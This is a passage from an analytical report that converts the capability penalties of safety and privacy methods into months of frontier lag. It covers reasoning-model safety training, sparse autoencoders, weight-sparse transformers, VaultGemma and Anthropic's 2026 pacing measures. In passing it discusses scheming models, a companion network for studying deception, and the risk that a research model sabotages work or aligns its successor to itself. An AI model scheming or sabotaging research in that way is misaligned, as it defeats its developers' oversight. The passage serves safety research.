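Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 differs from the other three metrics because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The lack of acceleration on this metric is therefore less certain than the acceleration on the other three.

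A safety measure might remove an amount of ability that took ten months to gain on every metric before reasoning models. That loss now equals four months of progress on a metric where progress has since become 2.5 times as fast, but still ten months on WeirdML V2, where the pace has not changed. The average of seven months would be inaccurate for both kinds of work.

If a safety measure sharply limits how long a model may reason, the model could lose some of the jump as well as some ordinary progress. Later improvements may depend on the long reasoning that the measure forbids, in which case the model would never fully recover the lost points. Dividing those points by the current pace would then be misleading, because it implies that a few months of normal improvement would restore them all.

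A four-month lag is a gap of 2 ECI points when the frontier gains 6 points a year, but 4.7 points when it gains 14. Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now", as thezvi puts it.

The assumed doubling time can change a lag estimated from time horizons, even when the models compared are the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from an organisation that promotes open software, estimates from METR's data that open models trail by about 4.4 months. This corresponds to closed models completing tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, with time horizons doubling every 5.5 months. With the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, the same ratio gives a lag of 2.9 months.

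### Copied skills and unreleased models

Distillation from closed models makes the lag of open models uneven across skills, which may not be true of a safety penalty. An open model can quickly learn the skills shown in a closed model's answers while remaining weaker elsewhere. thezvi thinks that Kimi K3 is partly distilled and is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in developing cyber exploits.

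A safety measure that filters the pretraining text might leave the opposite pattern, with gaps in knowledge but normal skill at using tools. The filtered model and an open-weight model could have the same ECI score and the same lag in months but be good at different things. So a developer can't use an open model with a similar score to predict what its own safer model will be able to do, though the open-weight lag can show how much a conversion depends on the metric.

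Lags based on public scores are too short because closed companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. If they hold a model for two months before release and open developers release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months is really six.

For a safety penalty, this error cancels if the company would hold the safer model and the ordinary one back from release for equally long, but not if it finishes a penalised model today and looks up when the public frontier had the same score. The company's rivals, and perhaps the company itself, may have had an equally good model in private some months before anyone released one. The company should use the dates when models finished training wherever it knows them, which will mostly be for its own models.

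## Penalties measured for actual safety and privacy designs

Researchers have measured the capability penalties of several real safety and privacy methods, and these penalties are equivalent to losing between about a week and several years of frontier progress. None of these methods was designed specifically to prevent scheming, but the measurements give a developer choosing a method for that purpose some idea of how large the penalties can be and which ones shrink with further work.

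### Safety training for reasoning models

Developers often train a reasoning model in two stages, first to work through problems and then to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability the second stage removes. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried one version of this data, DirectRefusal, with the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, and another, SafeChain, with a long chain of reasoning first.

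Before safety training, s1.1 gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of the test questions. SafeChain reduced that to 30.8 percent and DirectRefusal to 0.8 percent. The model's average score on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 56.3 percent with SafeChain and to 32.5 percent with DirectRefusal. The model scored 40.8 percent before its reasoning training, so DirectRefusal eliminated the entire gain from that training.

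The average is a poor basis for a conversion because one of the three benchmarks, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. SafeChain lowered the number of correct answers there from 12 to 9, which accounts for almost half of the 7.1-point drop in the average. GPQA is more useful because the pace of improvement on it is known. The table applies the log-odds method, corrected for guessing, using the frontier's pace on GPQA Diamond from August 2024 to July 2025. The three models date from around that time.

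| Model and safety data | GPQA score | Harmful answers | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4 → 30.8 | 1.9 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4 → 0.8 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.5 | 50.7 → 42.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 6.3 | 4.6 |
| LIMO32B, SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5 → 30.5 | 2.6 |
| LIMO32B, DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.8 | 29.5 → 1.2 | 5.5 |

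The largest penalty, 7.7 months, would shrink to 5.4 without the correction for guessing. The smaller penalties are uncertain because of chance variation in the scores. With SafeChain, s1.1 answered 14 fewer of 198 questions correctly, a drop of only about 1.4 standard errors, which luck could explain. The evidence is stronger on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the score fell from 91.6 to 87.4 percent, a little over two standard errors.

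LIMO32B had the worst tradeoff with SafeChain, losing eight points on GPQA and giving slightly more harmful answers than before. DeepSeek32B lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data, so the text resembled what DeepSeek32B would have produced itself. DeepSeek32B's safety also improved much less than that of s1.1.

These models were well below the frontier, and the training was crude, taking 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. The result also conflicts with SafeChain, which found that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks. The table is best read as showing the capability lost when a quick fix is applied to a finished model.

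*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Training GPT-3 on human preferences made it worse at reading comprehension, at completing everyday descriptions and at translating French into English. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raised the probability of the original pretraining text, and human raters liked the answers just as much. The largest model tested had 175 billion parameters, the full size of GPT-3, so this was a frontier result for its time.

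The raters also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. By that measure the penalty was strongly negative. But the raters were judging how helpfully the models answered customers' ordinary requests, and a small model can be more helpful than a large one without being more capable.

A similar remedy for reasoning models would mix reasoning problems into the safety stage, which in the *Safety Tax* experiments contained only safety data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies researchers have tried since, including safety data distilled from an existing reasoning model and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning traces give a better trade-off. That finding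 is hard to reconcile with DirectRefusal, which has the shortest traces and the largest losses, unless those losses occurred because every trace was identical.

*SAVeR²* (2026), from November, replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The aim is to make a model safer without reducing its general ability.

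*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, was one of the most effective for ordinary language models. If the remaining loss is about one point on GPQA, as it was for DeepSeek32B, it equals roughly a week of frontier progress.

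Safety training may make a model refuse legitimate requests, a penalty that benchmarks don't measure. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The competitors were more widely adopted, though Leike notes that they differed in other ways too.

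### Extra computing for every answer

Some safety methods leave a model's ability intact but make each answer more expensive. Leike measures a penalty as extra inference compute, which suits these methods. A developer can convert this penalty into time by replacing g in the usual formula with p, the factor by which the price of a given result falls each year. This gives the number of months until the safer model costs what the ordinary one costs today.

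*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates p from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. It compares the cost of running a whole benchmark on models with equal scores, and finds that this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Earlier estimates, based on the price per token, were as high as 1,000-fold, but reasoning models write many more tokens per question, which cancels part of the saving.

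Part of the fall in price came from competition between sellers. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which carry little markup because any hosting company can offer them. They also divided out the falling price of hardware. Better algorithms accounted for the remaining threefold fall each year.

| Price of a fixed result falls each year by | 10 percent more compute | 30 percent more | 100 percent more |
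|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (algorithms only) | 1.0 months | 2.9 months | 7.6 months |
| 5× | 0.7 months | 2.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 0.5 months | 1.4 months | 3.6 months |

Leike's model that always writes two answers is in the last column. The model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks is in the 30 percent column. Leike mistakenly gives 40 percent for this model, which would add about two weeks at the 5- and 10-fold rates. Both models are illustrations that nobody has measured at any scale. The percentage in such schemes does not depend on model size, although a better model might need the extra answers less often.

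The lower two rows apply to a customer who buys answers at market prices. The first row applies to a company with a fixed number of chips, because neither a price war nor cheaper hardware gives it more computing. Other price data agree with the middle of the range but also show why market prices are a doubtful guide. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) gives figures showing that the price of output at GPT-4's level fell by a factor of more than 40 between early 2023 and early 2025, or about 6.3 per year. It also warns that some providers were selling below cost to win customers, which can't continue indefinitely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of input fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That is a factor of at least 3.9 per year, but the median covers whatever models were on sale, and those changed over time.

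The rate at which prices fall also depends on how hard the task is. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. At these rates, falling prices offset a doubling of inference compute in 2.4 months for work that only the best models can do and in almost 16 months for work that was already easy.

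These figures measure a lag in cost, not in capability. Frontier developers already tolerate rapid increases in this kind of cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a frontier model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. At that rate, developers double their inference costs every three to eight months even without any safety method.

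A safety measure that capped spending per question would leave a developer increasingly far behind. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per question, so a developer that held this spending constant would improve at about half the usual rate and be about six months behind after a year. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making answers more expensive.

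Leike thinks even a 10-fold or 100-fold penalty could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers. With prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year, a 10-fold penalty takes 12 to 17 months to make up. Models built for readability have penalties of this size.

### Reading GPT-4 through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that people can recognise what many of the features stand for. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. To find out how much it missed, they replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

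GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This is a compute multiplier of 10, or 10 months of progress at g = 15 and 7 months at g = 50, the value of g if software progresses tenfold a year.

Researchers also often compare the loss with what happens when they set the layer's activity to zero, which ruins the model. On that scale the same damage looks trivial, because the autoencoder recovers 98.2 percent of the performance. A developer who saw only that figure would probably not guess that the method wastes nine tenths of the training compute.

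This penalty applies only if the developer runs the model through the autoencoder. If the developer only reads the features while GPT-4 runs normally, the model loses no capability and the only overhead is running the autoencoder. In that case, the ten months measure how much of GPT-4's capability the features don't capture.

This is one of the few large penalties measured on a leading company's main model, though GPT-4 was already more than a year old. It comes from replacing a single layer, and replacing every layer would probably produce a larger one. The penalty also tends to grow with model size. For a given number of active features, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and the returns from enlarging the autoencoder diminished faster.

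### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that are easier to understand. Each neuron in an ordinary model connects to many others, which makes it hard to trace why the model gives an answer. The researchers trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

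The mechanisms in these models are much simpler than those in ordinary models. For 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The mechanism for closing a string has 12 components joined by 9 connections, few enough for a person to understand completely.

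These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The table converts such factors using the training formula for training compute and the two market rates from *The Price of Progress* for running costs.

| Compute multiplier | Training, g = 15 | Training, g = 50 | Running, prices fall 5× a year | Running, prices fall 10× a year |
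|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 14 months | 34 months | 24 months |
| 1,000 | 31 months | 21 months | 52 months | 36 months |

At g = 15, a weight-sparse model trained today with a frontier developer's full budget would be about as capable as the best models were at some point between May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and March 2025. A lead of two to nine months would be too short to make up for that lag.

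The developer would also pay more to run the model. Inference compute rises roughly with the square root of training compute, so an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of today's budget costs about a tenth as much to run as today's best model. The weight-sparse version costs 100 times as much to run as that ordinary model, so it costs about ten times as much as today's best. If the multiplier were 1,000 instead of 100, it would cost about 32 times as much as today's best.

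Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that years of improvements to ordinary models would work equally well in weight-sparse ones. The researchers propose the more modest goal of building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a readable version made with the same recipe would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as many current frontier runs. If none of the software progress since 2020 carried over, the lag would be more than six years.

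Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement, partly because many neurons stop working during training. But part of the penalty comes from hardware. In an H100, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers do about 16 times as many operations a second as all its other units combined. Zeros scattered at random generally prevent the chip from using these fast units efficiently. Arranging the zeros in a regular pattern can at most double the speed, which would take three months off the 20 to 31 months. The researchers conclude that weight-sparse models can never match ordinary ones in hardware efficiency and are unlikely to reach frontier capabilities.

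Nobody knows whether the multiplier would hold at frontier scale. Making the model wider while keeping the number of surviving weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights. Later work has done more to increase the benefits than to reduce the penalty. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

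A less expensive way to use the method is to keep the ordinary model in service and train a weight-sparse companion to imitate its internal steps. In tests on small models, a change the researchers made in the companion had the expected effect in the original. They suggest training a companion only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Of the designs in this section, this comes closest to a defence against scheming. The deployed model would lose no capability, and the developer's only added expense would be training the companion.

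### VaultGemma and the direct dating method

Sinha and McKenna (2025) dated Google's VaultGemma, a privately trained model with one billion parameters, directly by matching it to an older model of equal ability, GPT-2. In *VaultGemma*, the announcement of the model, they concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

VaultGemma's penalty comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one piece of training data. At each training step, the method caps each example's influence and adds random noise to the average. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, states that removing any single sequence of 1,024 tokens changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a negligible chance of failure. Google found no sign that the model had memorised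 its training text, while all its ordinary Gemma models had memorised some.

The noise does less harm when the developer averages over more examples, so private training uses very large batches. VaultGemma processed about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps, or 53 trillion tokens in total. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3 used, but VaultGemma performs like GPT-2.

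That comparison provides a check on the formula. Outside estimates of GPT-2's training compute are around 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so VaultGemma used about 160 times as much. Reaching GPT-2's level today also takes less compute than it did in 2019, by a factor of about 40 according to Byrnes's breakdown of the nanochat project, or about 600 if software progress is threefold a year. Multiplying these factors by 160 gives a compute multiplier of roughly 6,400 to 100,000. At g = 15, the penalty is then 39 to 51 months, somewhat less than five years.

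The two methods give different results because GPT-2 was a leading model in 2019, while VaultGemma's budget was far from leading in 2025. xAI trained Grok 4 that year with about 1,600 times as much compute, which is equivalent to another 33 months of progress. Adding those months to the penalty puts VaultGemma six to seven years behind the 2025 frontier, consistent with the six and a half years since OpenAI announced GPT-2. Dating a model directly therefore combines the penalty from the safety method with every other reason the model is weak. Putting five years into the formula would give a multiplier of about 760,000, which is at least seven times too high.

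A fairer comparison is with Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size from March 2025. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out 64 months earlier. If small models improved steadily over those 64 months, the point where VaultGemma's score falls between the other two shows how many months it lags behind Gemma 3. The last three rows use scores from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which tested how much of what each model writes about a topic is factually correct.

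| Test | GPT-2 | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Months behind Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.1 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 62 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 47.9 | 39.1 | 61.0 | more than 64 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 6.0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 54 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 27.7 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 23 |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 62 |
| Factual accuracy, pretraining topics | 17.6 | 22.0 | 26.6 | 33 |

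The lag ranges from under two years to more than five. The 23-month lag on AI topics is almost certainly too short, because GPT-2's training text predates most knowledge about modern AI, which makes VaultGemma look closer to Gemma 3. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma scores below GPT-2, so the two reference models can't be used to estimate the lag. The technical report scores all three models on six standard benchmarks, and VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three and loses on three, so "about the level of GPT-2" is a fair description of its average performance but not a reliable one of any particular skill.

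Nobody has measured the penalty for differentially private training near the frontier, and it probably grows with scale. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models with up to 778 million parameters, trained with different amounts of noise. With 10^22 FLOP, the best size for a private model was about 10^8 parameters, compared with about 10^10 for an ordinary one. Private training needs so many examples per step that little compute is left for a larger model.

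McKenna and colleagues found that the right balance of model size, batch size and number of steps needs only a fifth to a hundredth of the compute that standard settings do, which reduces the penalty by 7 to 20 months at g = 15. Google used these results to plan VaultGemma, so its five-year penalty already reflects that reduction. Sinha and McKenna expect better ways of adding the noise to narrow the gap further.

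More compute alone may not narrow the gap. McKenna and colleagues found that, for any fixed amount of data and strength of privacy, there is a point beyond which extra compute hardly improves the model. With data from 100 million people and a strict privacy guarantee, that point came at around 10^20 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. An ordinary model keeps improving past that point, so beyond some level of ability no finite multiplier k lets the private model catch up. The formula then has no solution, and only the direct method can still assign the model a date.

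## A postponed training run and a waiting period before use

Some safety measures delay the developer without reducing a model's capabilities, so there is no percentage to convert. In November 2026, Anthropic announced two such measures, a six-week postponement of a training run and a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. Forecasters estimate that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, while the wait will delay superintelligence by more than a month.

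Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes both steps. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei also wants a law that imposes a similar wait on every frontier company, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, with an agency that could lengthen it.

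The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran these measures through its model of how AI progress speeds up once AI does the research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

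| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
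| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both rely on the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

### Why six weeks shrink to two or three days

Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while the large training run is postponed, and the January run can use everything they find. If software progress is tenfold a year, six weeks of it makes training 1.3 times as efficient, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stock of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang and gives it as one reason a waiting period should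 not block training.

Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 5 to 7 percent faster, Anthropic would lose two or three days of research by going without it for 42 days. That range is worked backwards from Lifland's result, but it seems plausible for one model's contribution. The loss happens only once, and Lifland thinks the modeled loss is slightly too small.

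Customers may still get the new model six weeks late. The frontier advances 16.6 ECI points a year, so six weeks equals about two points. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same postponement can therefore erase much of a company's product lead while barely delaying a distant milestone.

The postponement may shorten the product lead by less than six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be risky after such a public statement, since someone inside would probably expose it. That risk makes outright deception less likely, but it doesn't establish when the run would otherwise have started.

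### When a weaker model slows the search for its successor

The waiting period works differently because it acts on the models that do the research. Let P be a developer's progress from today, counted in months at today's pace. A simple equation for its speed is

**dP/dt = s × e^(cP)**

Here c sets how much each month of progress speeds up research, and s is the share of normal research speed that remains after a safety measure. If AI contributes nothing to research, c is zero and progress is steady.

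If research speed doubles with every twelve months of progress, c is ln(2)/12, or 0.058. This is a rough value, but Anthropic's recent record would imply about the same one if AI had caused all of the company's acceleration.

The table compares two developers' progress after a year. One starts a month behind and then does research at full speed. The other starts level but does research 10 percent more slowly, so s is 0.9.

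| Developer | Progress without feedback | Progress with feedback | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.0 | 20.5 | none |
| One-off lag of one month | 11.0 | 17.5 | 1.0 months |
| Research 10 percent slower | 10.8 | 16.9 | 1.2 months |

The slower developer falls behind the other after ten months, and its lag keeps growing.

Feedback does not lengthen the one-off lag. A developer that is a month behind has the research help that its rivals had a month ago, so it makes the same progress they did, one month later. But progress speeds up, so the same lag leaves a larger capability gap over time. After a year, the one-month lag equals three months of progress at today's pace.

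A capability penalty on every research model lowers the growth rate. If each model is weaker by δ months of progress, research runs at e^(−cδ) of its normal speed. A one-month penalty slows research by 5.6 percent, and a 1.8-month penalty slows it by 10 percent.

### Why 14 days grow to 37

Under a waiting period of w months, the model doing the research is always w months old. The equation becomes

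**dP/dt = e^(c × P(t − w))**

where P(t − w) is the progress the developer had made w months earlier. As Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. At today's pace, using a model that is 14 days old slows research by 2.6 percent, and using one that is 60 days old slows it by 11 percent.

The slowdown then grows for two reasons. Each new model arrives a little later because an older model helped to build it, and these delays add up. A model of a given age also falls further behind as progress speeds up. Once research runs four times as fast as today, a 14-day wait slows research by about a tenth and a 60-day wait by more than a third.

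For short waits, the total delay is a little less than w × ln(S), where w is the length of the wait and S is the speed of research at the milestone, relative to today's, if there were no wait. If AI never speeds up research, S is 1 and the wait causes no delay. If research is about three times as fast by the milestone, the delay roughly equals the wait, as in Lifland's estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

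With S at 20, solving the equation numerically gives a delay of 37 days for the 14-day wait and about 130 days for the 60-day wait. The value of 20 was chosen to match Gould and Bostock's 37, so only the second result is a test, and it is close to their 126. Their model is far more detailed, but this one mechanism seems to account for most of its results. The mechanism also explains why the longer wait adds less delay per day of waiting. A 60-day wait slows the acceleration itself, so there is less acceleration to delay.

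### Research models and public products

A waiting period can cover a company's own research, its public products or both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish rules for internal use from "uniform" rules that also cover release. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so customers could in principle have a model before the company uses it for that research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage, because society sees a model before that model helps build the next one.

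A penalty on public products reduces sales but does not directly slow research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds the same difference between products and research in an economic model of a company that needs more compute for safety work. New capabilities are delayed if the company takes that compute from capability research, but not if it takes it from customers. However, Gan assumes that the company's stock of compute is already committed. Over several years, lost sales could leave the company with fewer chips, in which case a penalty on products would slow research too.

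A developer whose safety method sets its models back might therefore be tempted to use it only in the models it sells, where it would not slow research. The method that doubles training compute, for example, sets a model back by 3.1 months. Using it in research models as well would slow research by about 16 percent, and the developer's methods would fall about two months further behind over the next year.

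But a scheming model is probably most dangerous inside the company, which is also where a defence against scheming causes the longest delay. The AI Futures Project favours older research models partly because they postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the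 acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The factor of two depends on which models are included and how the benchmarks are analysed. Different analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the factor to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised one estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

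Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public statement was also a little lower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the company said in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The difference hardly affects the conversion, but it matters for Anthropic because the company's safety policy treats a factor of two as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by July.

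Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and how hard it is for people to judge their own speed-up accurately.

There is less evidence for OpenAI. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had begun to drive its own improvement across the industry, and Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying, but neither statement is a measurement. The figures from Naam mentioned earlier, for the tasks that OpenAI's staff assign, even suggest slower growth between June and October than METR's trend does.

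The 80 percent is the most disputed number. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments, and that those chips deserve part of the credit. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of the acceleration. If c is half the value used above, the 14-day wait delays the same milestone by about 20 days instead of 37.

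The equation also applies to a step that has attracted less attention than the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that removed a tenth of its research labour, software progress would slow by 5.6 percent, or about 20 days a year. This loss would recur every year and is several times the modelled effect of the postponed run. Removing a tenth of the compute for experiments would slow progress by about 17 days a year.

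### Objections to the forecasts

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a simpler estimate of the delay from the 14-day wait. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return, and all work stops during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many. Assuming that all work stops also overstates the delay, which is why 84 days is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure.

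The AI Futures Project models a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland describes as generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might upgrade its research model in steps too small to count. To close this gap, annawang suggests applying the wait to a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, so that small steps would add up. The developer would file a fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended.

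The forecasts also depend on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement, or research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model that separates judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at scale, which researchers can test, from judging whether the measured result reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures model, AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lowering that rate to 0.5 for the second kind of judgement alone moves the forecast arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

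This one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, far more than any of the waiting periods does. A wait might also achieve less in such a world, since AI would speed up research less. The AI Futures Project tells sceptics of rapid self-improvement that a rule about old research models has its largest effect if takeoff is fast, so those who expect a slow takeoff should expect the rule to be a small burden. The argument seems sound for a regulator, but a developer choosing between safety measures still needs to know whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

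ronbodkin notes that both versions also fix the growth of compute in advance, at about 180 percent a year. A delay in the model therefore never costs a company the revenue that would have paid for more chips. For a two-week wait on internal use this hardly matters, though a long wait that also covered products could cost more than the model suggests.

Gould and Bostock themselves complain that the delays are too small. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait adds only about a third of a year. The AI Futures Project has tentatively suggested allowing AI research only with models at least nine months old. In the simple equation above, with S at 20, a nine-month wait delays the milestone by about 13 months.

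A cap on research compute could gain a similar amount of time sooner. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, an unrestricted company uses 64 percent of its compute for this research. By Greenblatt's equation, cutting that share to 15 percent would roughly halve the pace of software progress, and slow it further once the company has fewer chips to run its AI researchers on. elifland and romeo consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would prefer to combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later.

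If a company acts alone, each of these delays shortens its lead. A law that binds every American company would keep their order the same but shorten their lead over Chinese models. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that. The AI Futures Project expects the real loss to be smaller, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.
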